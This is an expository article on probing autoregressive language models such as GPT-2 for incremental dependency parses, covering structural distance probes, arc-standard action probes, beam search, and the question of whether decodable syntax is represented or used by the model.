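# Probing language models for incremental syntactic structure, and what probe results show

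## Language models, dependency trees and the logic of probing

Probing is a method for studying what a trained neural network has learned. A researcher runs text through the network, records the vectors of numbers it computes along the way, and trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those vectors. The original network's weights stay fixed during this training. Since the mid-2010s, computational linguists have probed networks for parts of speech, word structure, sentence length, and syntax, which is how words combine into phrases and clauses.

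Syntax is an interesting target for probing because language models learn to produce grammatical sentences by predicting words in ordinary text, without being given parse trees. Linguists would like to know whether the models work out sentence structure or use some simpler method. People hear and read words one after another, even though the structure of the first half of a sentence can depend on the second half. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text in the same order. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, built probes to recover an unfinished parse from GPT-2's internal vectors at each word, then altered those vectors to see whether the model's predictions would change.

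### How a language model processes a sentence

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. GPT-2 is an autoregressive language model, which means that it works in one direction: from the words so far it computes, for every item in its vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

```
P(w_1 ... w_n) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × ... × P(w_n | w_1 ... w_(n-1))
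```

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the words that actually follow in a large body of text receive higher probability.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and it uses a stack of layers to turn input words into output probabilities. It first looks up a vector for each token, which may be a whole word or only a piece of one. Researchers usually average the vectors of a word's pieces. Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of other words, and a small feed-forward network transforms each vector on its own. Both add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) treats the residual stream as the token's representation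 at each stage. The value of this vector for the i-th word at a given layer is that word's hidden state, h_i. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. After the last layer, a final map turns the hidden state of the most recent word into probabilities for the next one.

In GPT-2, each word attends only to itself and the words before it, so its hidden states don't change when later words are added. In a sentence that begins *Even though the band left the party*, at every layer the hidden state of *party* is the same whether the next word is *went* or *early*. If GPT-2 revises its analysis of a sentence, the revision can therefore appear only in the hidden states of later words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is bidirectional. It is trained to fill in blanked-out words, and its attention runs both ways, so a new word at the end of the sentence, such as *went*,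 can change the hidden states of all the words before it, including *party*. ELMo, a slightly older model that appears in the same studies, gets a similar effect by joining a left-to-right network to a right-to-left one.

### Dependency trees and how to score them

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to exactly one other word, called its head. The exception is the main word, usually a verb, which attaches to an artificial node called ROOT. In *The dog bit the vet*, the main word is *bit*, its dependents are *dog* and *vet*, and each article depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so *dog* and *vet* are two links apart and the two articles are four links apart. A word's depth is its distance from the main word, so *bit* has depth 0, *dog* has depth 1 and the first *The* has depth 2.

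A labeled tree also gives the type of each link, such as subject or object. Most syntactic probes ignore the types and recover an unlabeled tree. A tree is projective if one can draw all its links above the sentence without crossings. Most English sentences have projective trees. An exception is *She met a man yesterday who sings*, where the link from *man* to *sings* crosses the one from *met* to *yesterday*. Eisape and colleagues leave such sentences out because the parsing procedure behind their probes can build only projective trees.

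The correct trees usually come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with hand-annotated phrase structure. A program converts this structure into dependencies, and a probe's score measures agreement with the conventions the program follows. Grammarians differ on these conventions, for instance on whether the preposition or the noun heads the phrase *in the house*.

There are two common scores. Suppose a parser makes a mistake in the second half of the example:

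| Word | Correct head | Predicted head |
|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog |
| dog | bit | bit |
| bit | ROOT | ROOT |
| the | vet | bit |
| vet | bit | the |

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head, which here is three out of five, or 60%. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) ignores which end of a link is the head and drops the link to ROOT. The correct tree has four links between words, and the prediction contains three of them, so UUAS is 75%. The link between *the* and *vet* counts as correct even though the parser has its direction wrong. Because the same parse scores higher on UUAS, a UAS from one study is not comparable with a UUAS from another.

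### Surprisal and an ambiguous sentence

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a model. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context:

```
S(w_t) = −log P(w_t | w_1 ... w_(t-1))
```

With logarithms to base 2, a word of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit and a word of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its words, so researchers can compare whole continuations of a sentence.

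*Even though the band left the party went on* is a garden-path sentence, meaning that readers tend to analyze its beginning in a way that a later word rules out. Most readers first take *the party* as the object of *left*, but the next word, *went*, needs a subject, and *the party* is the only candidate. Linguists call this the NP/Z ambiguity because *left* may have a noun phrase (NP) as its object or no object (Z, for zero). In a dependency tree, *party* depends on *left* under the NP analysis and on *went* under the Z analysis.

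Some verbs make this mistake more likely than others. A party can't be performed, so *Even though the band performed the party went on* causes less trouble. If a model is sensitive to this property of verbs, *went on* should have a higher surprisal after *left* than after *performed*, and Eisape and colleagues use this contrast in their tests. But a difference in surprisal doesn't show much about how the model produces it. The model might track an unfinished tree, or it might have learned that certain verbs and certain continuations seldom occur together.

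In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt (2019) distinguishes observational studies from constructive ones. Observational studies, such as the NP/Z comparison, measure a network's behaviour on the task it was trained for. In constructive studies, such as Hewitt's work with Christopher Manning on the structural probe, researchers propose a specific way the network might encode a property, then train a probe to look for it.

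### The distance probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, started from the observation that tree distances determine the tree. Anyone who has the distance between every pair of words can rebuild the undirected tree by linking the pairs at distance 1. So they looked for tree distance in the geometry of the hidden states. A hidden state must encode much besides syntax, and for this reason they did not expect raw distances between vectors to match. Their hypothesis was that some linear map B, the same for all sentences, sends the hidden states into a space where the squared distance between two words approximates their distance in the tree:

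```
d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))
```

The entries of the matrix B are the probe's only parameters. Training chooses them to minimise the gap between the two kinds of distance over a treebank, where s is a sentence, |s| its length and d_T the distance in the correct tree:

```
min over B of  Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_(i,j) | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |
```

For a new sentence, the probe computes the squared distance between every pair of words and then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the lowest total distance. UUAS measures how closely this tree matches the correct one.

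An invented three-word example shows the steps. In *The dog barked*, the tree runs from *barked* to *dog* to *The*. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 1, 5) for *The*, (1, 0, −3) for *dog* and (0, 0, 2) for *barked*. The raw squared distances are 65 between *The* and *dog*, 26 between *dog* and *barked*, and 11 between *The* and *barked*. A spanning tree uses the two shortest links, so it wrongly attaches the article to the verb. If B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, which might encode something about meaning, the points become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, which exactly match the tree distances and give the correct spanning tree. A less accurate probe that gave 1.2, 0.9 and 1.7 would have a nonzero loss but still produce the right tree, so the distances can be quite inaccurate without lowering UUAS.

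Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than plain distance but did not explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, where they proved that squared distances can match the distances in any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. In their construction, the main word is at zero and each dependent is one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to every other link. Two words m links apart in the tree are then separated by m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is m. The three-word example is built this way. Plain distance fails even for a verb with three dependents, as in *She gave him flowers*. Each dependent should be 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents, so every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible with three points.

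Distances don't show the direction of a link, but depths do, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a depth probe, with its own matrix B, so that the squared length of the vector Bh_i approximates the word's depth in the tree. In the example, the squared lengths are 0 for *barked*, 1 for *dog* and 2 for *The*.

On the Penn Treebank test sentences the distance probe gave these results:

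| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next, no probe | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors, averaged over the sentence with more weight on near words | 51.7 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained layer's row is the baseline. A network with random weights has learned no grammar, yet a probe on top of it still recovers about 60% of the links because it can use the identity and rough position of the words. The evidence for learned syntax is the roughly 20 points gained over this baseline. The depth probe shows a similar pattern. It identifies the main word in 90.1% of sentences from BERT-large's layer 16, 64.4% from the untrained layer, and 54.3% from word vectors without any context. Hewitt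 and Manning also limited the number of dimensions B could map into, and accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024.

Eisape and colleagues trained the distance probe on GPT-2 and found that GPT-2 did nearly as well as bidirectional models of similar size, even though its hidden states never take later words into account. The largest version, GPT2-XL, matched BERT-base in how well the predicted distances correlated with the true ones (0.85 for both). In the sentence about the band, the spanning tree attached *party* to *left* before the model processed *went*, as in the NP analysis, and to *went* afterwards.

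The new word's position changed the tree, while the states of *left* and *party* and the distance between them stayed the same. If *left* and *party* are 1.5 apart, and *went* is between them at a distance of 1 from each, the spanning tree has the shortest total length when it connects them through *went*, so it no longer links them directly. The correct distance between *left* and *party* is 1 under the NP analysis and 2 under the Z analysis, so an intermediate value leaves both analyses possible. Eisape and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 handles ambiguity in roughly this way, by giving words positions that preserve the uncertainty until later words resolve it.

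However, a spanning tree is an awkward way to describe an unfinished sentence. It must connect every word, including words whose heads have not yet appeared, and it gives a single parse with no probabilities for the alternatives. Because of these two problems, Eisape and colleagues developed incremental probes, which assign probabilities to the steps of a parser.

The distance probe is still in use. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained it on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two autoregressive models much larger than GPT-2. Vigneaux and colleagues applied it to five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, and split the UUAS by type of link. In all five, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of separation between head and dependent, then levelled off. Accuracy was among the lowest for the link between a main verb and the verb of an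 adverbial clause, which is the link between *went* and *left* in the sentence about the band. A probe can therefore average around 80% and still do poorly on the links that garden-path sentences depend on.

### From a good score to a claim about the model

People often move from a good probe score to the conclusion that a model parses sentences and relies on the parse. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

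1. The probe recovers most of the correct tree for sentences outside its training set.
2. It succeeds because the hidden states carry information about the tree, and not because the probe learned to parse.
3. The arrangement that the probe finds in the hidden states is the model's own way of encoding the tree.
4. Later steps of the model's computation depend on that encoding when the model predicts words.

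Only the accuracy on new sentences comes straight out of a probing experiment.

Taken literally, the claim that the hidden states carry information about the tree is close to trivial. The words of a sentence largely determine its tree, and Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a network's activations preserve most of the information in its input. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the words and then parse them itself. Hewitt and Manning guarded against this by restricting their probe to a linear map, and the poor scores for context-free word vectors suggest that the restriction works. The restriction also changes the claim, because the interesting finding is now that the tree is easy to extract. Judging whether it is easy enough requires control experiments, which give a probe comparable tasks that involve no syntax.

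It is harder to conclude from a probe's success that the model itself encodes trees. In the post, Hewitt concedes that a probe tests only whether the property is present in a form that this particular probe can read. Training on correct trees will find whatever combination of directions best predicts tree distance. Those directions might belong to a single encoding of structure, or they might be a mixture of cues, such as part of speech and closeness in the sentence, that the model keeps for unrelated reasons. A probe can also miss structure that is present, because a model might encode trees in a form that no linear map can read.

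Eisape and colleagues say that good probe performance does not show that the model's predictions depend on the encoding. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, likewise calls the lesson of a successful probe "less obvious" than the success itself.

A probe can recover the correct answer from a model's hidden states far more often than the model gives it. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) showed this in *Encoded but Not Decoded* with sentences like *John told Mary to leave* and *John promised Mary to leave*. Mary is the one who leaves in the first sentence, while in the second it is John, the more distant noun. They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, had models choose between the two names, and trained linear probes to make the same choice from the hidden states. For sentences of the *promised* type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered questions correctly 25% of the time, while the best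 probe reached 90%. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct picked the right paraphrase for 58% of these sentences, while the probe was right every time.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. The probe figure is the best over many layers and many combinations of input words, which inflates it when there are only 48 items, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The models were also choosing between answers to an explicit question, not predicting the next word of running text, so they may well use the information elsewhere. Still, in all seven models the best probe did better than the model's average behaviour. So for a given task, information can be easy to read from the hidden states and have little effect on the output.

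### Decodable, represented, used

We can replace the loose statement that a model "has syntax" with three claims, each stronger than the last. A parse is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. It is *represented* if the model has a state that stands for it. It is *used* if that state affects what the model does.

Philosophers have long asked what makes a state represent something, and the fields that borrow the word "representation" answer differently. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the answers into levels. In the most permissive sense, a state represents anything it carries information about. A stricter sense requires that the information be useful for the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could use. Signals from the retina, for instance, contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout can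 recover it only after much further processing in the brain. The strictest sense requires that the system use the state, giving it a causal role. Researchers commonly take success with a linear probe as a sign of usable format. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can hold useful information in an accessible format and still have no effect on behaviour.

Harding turns the philosophical discussion into tests for language models. In this proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

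**Information.** The information that hidden states h carry about a property T is their mutual information:

```
I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about the analysis T before seeing the hidden states h, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average loss (its cross-entropy, the mean surprisal of the correct answer under the probe's predictions) cannot fall below H(T | h) in expectation, so H(T) minus that loss gives a lower bound on the information h carries about T. Suppose two analyses are equally likely, which makes H(T) one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits then shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.6 bits about the choice. A poor probe does not show that the information is absent, since a better probe may exist.

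To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would change a hidden state so that it carries less of that information, leave everything else about the state alone, and see whether the output gets worse. Both parts of this edit are hard. Nobody knows in what form the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the change to raise the uncertainty of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. To check that everything else has been left alone, Harding requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions as before. Harding's example is *The man with the children ... at us*, where a model should fill the gap with *waves* rather than *wave*. Suppose an experimenter erases the information that *man* is singular, and the preference for *waves* disappears. If the edit also scrambled the model's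 parse of the sentence, the loss of the preference is no evidence that the model was using number.

**Misrepresentation.** A state that represents something can also misrepresent it, and the error should help to explain failures. Harding's test is to correct the state and check whether the output improves. Suppose that, in the sentence about the band, GPT-2's hidden states encode *party* as the object of *left*. If shifting them towards the Z analysis makes *went* more probable, the states had misrepresented the sentence's structure and made the model's predictions worse. Harding's definition presupposes a true answer and does not address cases like this one, where the sentence could still continue either way at *party*, so that the NP analysis is an error only relative to a continuation the model has not yet received.

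Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, arrives at a similar list in a different way. Yetman takes four conditions as jointly sufficient for a system's state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The behaviour does not have to succeed. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round gets lost, but is still using a representation of the city.

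Harding and Yetman both treat use as part of representation, so on their accounts a model can hardly represent a parse that it never uses. But the experiments test representation and use by different means, which is a reason to keep a weaker middle claim. On this weaker reading, a model represents a parse if some state varies with the parse itself, in one format across many sentences, and not merely with things that tend to accompany the parse, such as the choice of verb or the distance between words. The state should also be able to take the wrong value. This reading leaves open whether later layers depend on the state. Someone who sides with Harding can regard such a state as a candidate representation until an intervention shows that it has an effect.

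### Which evidence bears on which claim

Parsing accuracy on new sentences, measured against good baselines and controls, supports the claim that a parse is decodable, but it gives little support to the other two claims.

Evidence that a model represents the parse has to separate syntactic structure from the features that usually occur with it. Constructed sentences can do this, for example by placing a misleading noun between a subject and its verb. Researchers can also train several probes based on different assumptions about the format and compare their performance, though a better score may just mean a more powerful probe. A third method is to check, sentence by sentence, whether a probe's output agrees with the model's own preferences. This agreement is stronger evidence than accuracy because it compares the probe with the model's behaviour instead of a linguist's annotation. However,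 the agreement can still result from a common cause. For example, replacing *left* with *performed* might change the probe's output and the surprisal of *went* through separate paths.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe recovers requires intervening on the model's activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a clear example from a model of a board game. A probe recovers from the activations whether there is a black tile on square e4. When researchers change the activations so that they correspond to a white tile instead, the model's moves become more appropriate to a white tile. The equivalent experiment for syntax shifts GPT-2's hidden states towards the Z analysis and measures whether *went on* becomes more probable. The probabilities of continuations that fit both analyses equally well should not change. If they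 do, the edit has probably disturbed more than the parse.

A null result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have changed the information in the form the probe reads while later layers rely on another copy, or other parts of the network may have compensated. An intervention on an early layer also passes through many steps before reaching the output. Harding warns that a large edit can push a hidden state outside its normal range and produce strange behaviour unrelated to the property in question.

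## Three probes for unfinished parses

In their motivating study, Eisape and colleagues applied the distance probe to GPT-2 and saw the spanning tree change when *went* came between *left* and *party* in the tree. A new word can remove a link between two earlier words in this way, but it can never create one. The spanning tree omits the direct link between two words whenever they are also joined by a path whose steps are all shorter, and because the distances between earlier words are fixed, later words cannot remove that path. This is enough for the NP/Z ambiguity, where *party* moves from an old head to a new one, but not for *Put the apple on the towel in the box*. Many readers first attach *on* to *put*, as the destination, and then attach it to *apple* instead when they reach *in the box*. All three words come before *in the box*, so a spanning tree that starts with the first analysis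 cannot change to the second.

Eisape and colleagues wanted a better probe because a spanning tree cannot represent open nodes, such as *band* in *Even though the band*, and comes without probabilities. They mention in a footnote that the second problem could be partly solved by treating a tree's summed distances as an energy, so that trees with a lower total are more probable. But every candidate would still be a complete tree over the words so far.

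### The arc-standard parser

To describe an unfinished sentence, Eisape and colleagues took over a parser that builds its tree in small steps from left to right. The arc-standard parser keeps a stack, which is a list that it changes only at one end. Each item on the stack is a partial tree, and the word at the top of that tree stands for the whole of it. Call the newest item s1 and the one just below it s2. At each step the parser takes one of three actions:

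- GEN puts the next word of the sentence on the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes s1 the head of s2.
- RIGHT-ARC makes s2 the head of s1.

After either kind of link, the head stays on the stack, and the dependent leaves with everything attached to it. The names give the direction of an arrow drawn from head to dependent, which points left when the later word is the head. GEN is short for "generate", because the original parser produces the sentence along with the tree. In probing, the sentence is given, so GEN only moves on to the next word.

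Here is the full run for *the dog bit the vet*, with the newest item on the right:

| Step | Action | New link (head → dependent) | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | | ROOT |
| 1 | GEN | | ROOT, the |
| 2 | GEN | | ROOT, the, dog |
| 3 | LEFT-ARC | dog → the | ROOT, dog |
| 4 | GEN | | ROOT, dog, bit |
| 5 | LEFT-ARC | bit → dog | ROOT, bit |
| 6 | GEN | | ROOT, bit, the |
| 7 | GEN | | ROOT, bit, the, vet |
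| 8 | LEFT-ARC | vet → the | ROOT, bit, vet |
| 9 | RIGHT-ARC | bit → vet | ROOT, bit |
| 10 | RIGHT-ARC | ROOT → bit | ROOT |

Five words take ten actions, because each word enters the stack once and receives a head once. In a real sentence the parser would also generate the period and attach it before the last step.

The parse state at any point is the stack with its partial trees. A spanning tree cannot represent the state at step 4, when the stack contains *dog*, which has its article but not yet a head, and *bit*, which has no links.

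A sequence of actions determines the tree, but several sequences can produce the same tree. In the example, the parser could leave *dog* on the stack, attach *vet* to *bit* first, and attach *dog* last. Training needs one correct sequence per tree, so a rule called an oracle selects one. The run above makes every link at the earliest permitted step.

Some links come late even at the earliest permitted step. A word that has left the stack cannot receive more dependents, so the parser can attach it to its head only when its phrase is complete. This never delays a LEFT-ARC in a projective tree, but often delays a RIGHT-ARC. In *He said she knew they left*, the stack grows to ROOT, *said*, *knew*, *left*, and the parser makes all three remaining links after the last word. English puts objects, subordinate clauses and many modifiers to the right of their heads, so the parser adds a good part of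 an English tree to the parse state only when a phrase is complete.

### The geometric action probe

All three probes turn GPT-2's hidden states into probabilities for the actions GEN, LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC. They predict the actions between one word and the next using only the hidden states of the words up to that point. Each probe is based on a different assumption about how GPT-2 encodes a parse state.

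The geometric action probe makes the strongest assumptions. It takes over the linear map B from the distance probe. Write δ_B(h_i, h_j) for the distance between two hidden states after the map, and ‖h‖_B for the length of a mapped hidden state, which stands for the word's depth in the tree. Then:

```
P(GEN)       = σ( (δ_B(h_s1, h_s2) − τ) / β )
P(LEFT-ARC)  = (1 − P(GEN)) × σ( (‖h_s2‖_B − ‖h_s1‖_B) / β )
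P(RIGHT-ARC) = (1 − P(GEN)) × σ( (‖h_s1‖_B − ‖h_s2‖_B) / β )
```

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The threshold τ sets the distance at which GEN reaches 50%, and β sets how sharply the probabilities change around that point. If the top two words are far apart, the probe predicts no link between them and moves on. If they are close, it predicts a link, with the deeper word as the dependent.

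The formula in the paper has the two depths the other way round, and Eisape and colleagues kept it that way in the published conference version. As printed, LEFT-ARC becomes more probable as s1 gets deeper, although s1 is the head. In explaining the formula, they correctly state that an arc from s1 to s2 becomes more probable as s2 gets deeper. Swapping the depths, as above, removes the conflict. The error is most likely in the printing or labelling, since a probe that started from well-trained depths and used the printed sign would reverse nearly every link.

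In an invented example, τ = 1.2 and β = 0.1. The distance probe matches squared distances to the tree, so words one link apart should be at an unsquared distance of 1 and words two links apart at about 1.4. The threshold falls between the two. After step 6 of the run, s1 is *the* and s2 is *bit*. If they are 1.4 apart, P(GEN) = σ(2) = 0.88, and the probe most likely moves on to *vet*, which is correct.

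Now s1 is *vet* and s2 is *the*. Suppose their distance is 1.0, the length for *vet* is 1.1 and the length for *the* is 1.3. Then:

```
P(GEN)       = σ(−2)        = 0.12
P(LEFT-ARC)  = 0.88 × σ(2)  = 0.78
P(RIGHT-ARC) = 0.88 × σ(−2) = 0.10
```

The probe attaches *the* to *vet*. With the sign as printed, the last two figures would swap, and *vet* would depend on *the*.

The same arithmetic turns the intermediate distances in the motivating study, which were inaccurate for the spanning tree, into probabilities that express uncertainty. If the squared distance between *left* and *party* is 1.5, halfway between the values for the NP and Z analyses, their unsquared distance is about 1.22. The probe then assigns a probability of 56% to GEN and 44% to a link.

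The geometric probe assumes that a single matrix B can capture both distance and depth, whereas Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix for each. One matrix can capture both in the ideal arrangement that Coenen and colleagues described, where the root word is at the origin and each link is a perpendicular unit step, but GPT-2 may not come close to that arrangement. The probe also assumes that a short distance means the parser should make the link now, which conflicts with arc-standard. In *left the party that was raging*, *party* is the object of *left*, so the two words are one link apart, but the parser has to wait for the relative clause before linking them. Even perfectly accurate distances would give the wrong action here, so if the geometric probe parses poorly, that isn't by itself evidence against a geometric encoding of the tree.

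### The MLP action probe

The MLP action probe drops the assumptions about distance and depth. It places the two hidden states end to end and passes them through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the ordinary feed-forward kind:

```
P(a) ∝ exp( e_aᵀ MLP([h_s1, h_s2]) + b_a )
```

Here *a* is one of the three actions, and the probe learns a vector e_a and a number b_a for each action. It exponentiates each action's score and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

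The MLP probe's only structural assumption is that the top two items of the stack contain what the parser needs, but the probe is much more flexible than a linear map. It has three layers, each as wide as GPT-2's hidden states. For the smallest GPT-2, the input has 1,536 numbers, so the first layer has more than a million weights. A network this size can learn from the treebank that a noun usually takes the article before it as a dependent, and it needs only the two words' parts of speech to apply that rule. Good predictions from this probe are therefore weaker evidence about GPT-2 than equally good predictions from a linear map.

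The geometric and MLP probes cannot distinguish some parser states that require different actions, because their formulas use only the vectors of the top two items. In *She said the dog bit the vet*, after the parser attaches *dog* to *bit*, the top two items are *said* and *bit*. The correct action is GEN, since the object is still to come. Four actions later, *bit* has its object and the top two items are again *said* and *bit*, but the correct action is now RIGHT-ARC. GPT-2's vectors for the two words have not changed, so the probe receives the same input and must give the same probabilities both times. For these two decisions, it can at best give each action a probability of about half.

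GPT-2 may well contain the information needed to resolve this uncertainty. The hidden state of *vet*, the newest word, could show that the clause is nearly complete. But *vet* left the stack when it became a dependent, so the probe no longer uses its hidden state. Some of the uncertainty in these two probes therefore comes from which hidden states they use as input, not from uncertainty in the language model.

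### The no-stack action probe

The no-stack action probe can look at every word so far. It has three parts:

```
v_j  = RNN(v_(j−1), a_j)
h~   = Attention(h_(<t), v_j)
P(a) ∝ exp( e_aᵀ MLP([h~, v_j]) + b_a )
```

A recurrent network with 200 units reads the actions in order and keeps a running summary of them, v_j. An attention step uses v_j to compute a weighted average, h~, of the hidden states of all the words before position t. An MLP then predicts the next action from h~ and v_j.

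In this design, no rule selects the two relevant words. The probe learns during training whether to spread its attention over the whole beginning of the sentence or concentrate it on a few words. The design has no explicit stack, but the past actions determine exactly which words would be on it, so a probe with the full history could in principle reconstruct it. The probe has to learn to do this from examples, whereas the MLP probe is given the result.

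The action history also separates the two visits to *said* and *bit*, because *bit* has acquired an object between them. This advantage may help explain why the no-stack probe was the best of the three at predicting single actions, even though the MLP probe built more accurate trees. Eisape and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train the no-stack probe on anything but the smallest GPT-2, so their results can't be used to compare the three designs on GPT2-XL.

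### Training on the Penn Treebank

The released code of Eisape and colleagues starts from two versions of the treebank, one with phrase structure and one with dependencies, and the Stanford CoreNLP software can produce the second from the first. The oracle turns each dependency tree into its sequence of actions. Every action then serves as a training example, with the current state as the input and the correct next action as the answer. *The dog bit the vet* supplies ten examples. Training minimises the summed surprisal of the correct actions:

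```
L = − Σ_j log P(a_j | state before a_j)
```

The probe also learns a vector for ROOT, which is not a word and so has no hidden state in GPT-2. Each probe is trained on one layer of one model, so comparing layers requires a separate probe for each.

The geometric probe first learns B by regression on tree distances and depths, as Hewitt and Manning's probes do. It then trains on parser actions with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate for the other two probes, so each step changes B only slightly. All three probes train for at most 40 passes over the data and stop early once progress stalls.

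The probe is always given the correct stack during training, but during parsing the stack depends on the probe's earlier decisions, and one mistake can produce a stack that never occurs in the training data. High accuracy on single actions therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on trees.

### Searching for the best parse

The simplest way to parse with a probe is to take the most probable action every time. This does badly with ambiguous sentences, because the parser can't undo an earlier action. A beam search instead keeps a fixed number of candidate parses, extends all of them, and discards the least probable.

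Parsing makes this harder than it sounds. The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and each further action can only lower it. One candidate may take three links before the next word and another none, so comparing candidates after equal numbers of actions would compare parses that have reached different words. Eisape and colleagues adapted a method from earlier neural parsers, word-synchronous beam search, in which candidates compete only once they have all reached the same word:

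1. Start with a single parse, whose stack contains only ROOT.
2. Run GPT-2 on the words read so far to get their hidden states.
3. Extend each parse with every promising series of links, up to the next GEN, and keep the ten best extensions of each.
4. Pool the extensions, at most 100 of them, and keep the ten best overall.
5. Return to step 2 for the next word. After the last word, continue each parse until only ROOT remains on the stack.

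At each step, the search includes only actions the parser's rules allow. For instance, GEN is the only option when ROOT is alone on the stack.

The ranking does not use GPT-2's next-word probabilities. A word's hidden state affects the score of a parse only by changing the probabilities of the links that come after the word. Eisape and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because any disambiguation by the search must come from the hidden states. They contrast this approach with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word from an explicit stack. In these models, a parse loses probability as soon as a word appears that is unlikely under it.

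Leaving out the word probabilities can make the wrong parse score higher in garden-path sentences. After *Even though the band left the party*, once the earlier words are attached to their heads, the stack is ROOT, *left*, *party*. Suppose the MLP probe gives RIGHT-ARC a probability of 0.7 here and GEN 0.3. The NP parse attaches *party* to *left* and then moves on to *went* with a probability of, say, 0.95, so its running product is 0.67. The Z parse moves on to *went* immediately and then attaches *party* to it with probability 0.95, so its product is 0.29.

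Both parses now have ROOT, *left*, *went* on the stack. The MLP probe takes the same vectors as input in both, so every later action has the same probability in both, and the NP parse keeps its lead until the end of the sentence. In that parse *went* has no subject, but no factor in the product penalises this. For the Z parse to win, GEN would have to beat RIGHT-ARC by enough at *party*, before the search has reached *went*. The geometric probe has the same limitation. The no-stack probe need not have it, because the two parses have different action histories and the probe can still attend to *party*.

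So the beam keeps the less likely analysis available, but with two of the three probes, a disambiguating verb does little to raise its rank. In the motivating study, by contrast, the spanning tree changed when *went* was added. Eisape and colleagues gave up some of that flexibility by moving to a parser with open nodes and probabilities.

### What GEN leaves open

The choice between RIGHT-ARC and GEN at *party* does not always match the choice between the NP and Z analyses. RIGHT-ARC links *party* to *left* as its object, which is the NP analysis. GEN moves on to the next word, as the parser should if *party* is the subject of a verb still to come, which is the Z analysis. But arc-standard also requires GEN when *party* is the object and has a modifier to its right. If the sentence continues *that was raging, the fans stayed*, the parser reads the relative clause, attaches it to *party*,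 and only then attaches *party* to *left*.

The table gives the correct action at *party*, after *the* has been attached, for five continuations of *Even though the band left the party*. The last column is for an arc-eager parser, a different design that makes rightward links earlier.

| Continuation | Head of *party* | Arc-standard | Arc-eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| *early, the fans stayed* | left | RIGHT-ARC | RIGHT-ARC |
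| *that was raging, the fans stayed* | left | GEN | RIGHT-ARC |
| *went on* | went | GEN | SHIFT |
| *that was raging went on* | went | GEN | SHIFT |
| *'s venue, the fans stayed* | venue | GEN | SHIFT |

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that *party* is the object, and m the probability that an object has a modifier still to come. An ideal arc-standard probe would give:

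```
P(RIGHT-ARC) = p × (1 − m)
P(GEN)       = (1 − p) + p × m
```

With p = 0.7 and m = 0.2, GEN has a probability of 0.44, although the probability that *party* is not the object is only 0.30. If *party* is certain to be the object, GEN still has a probability of 0.20. The probability of GEN is therefore an upper limit on the probability of the Z analysis, and a substantial value does not show that the model still assigns the Z analysis any probability.

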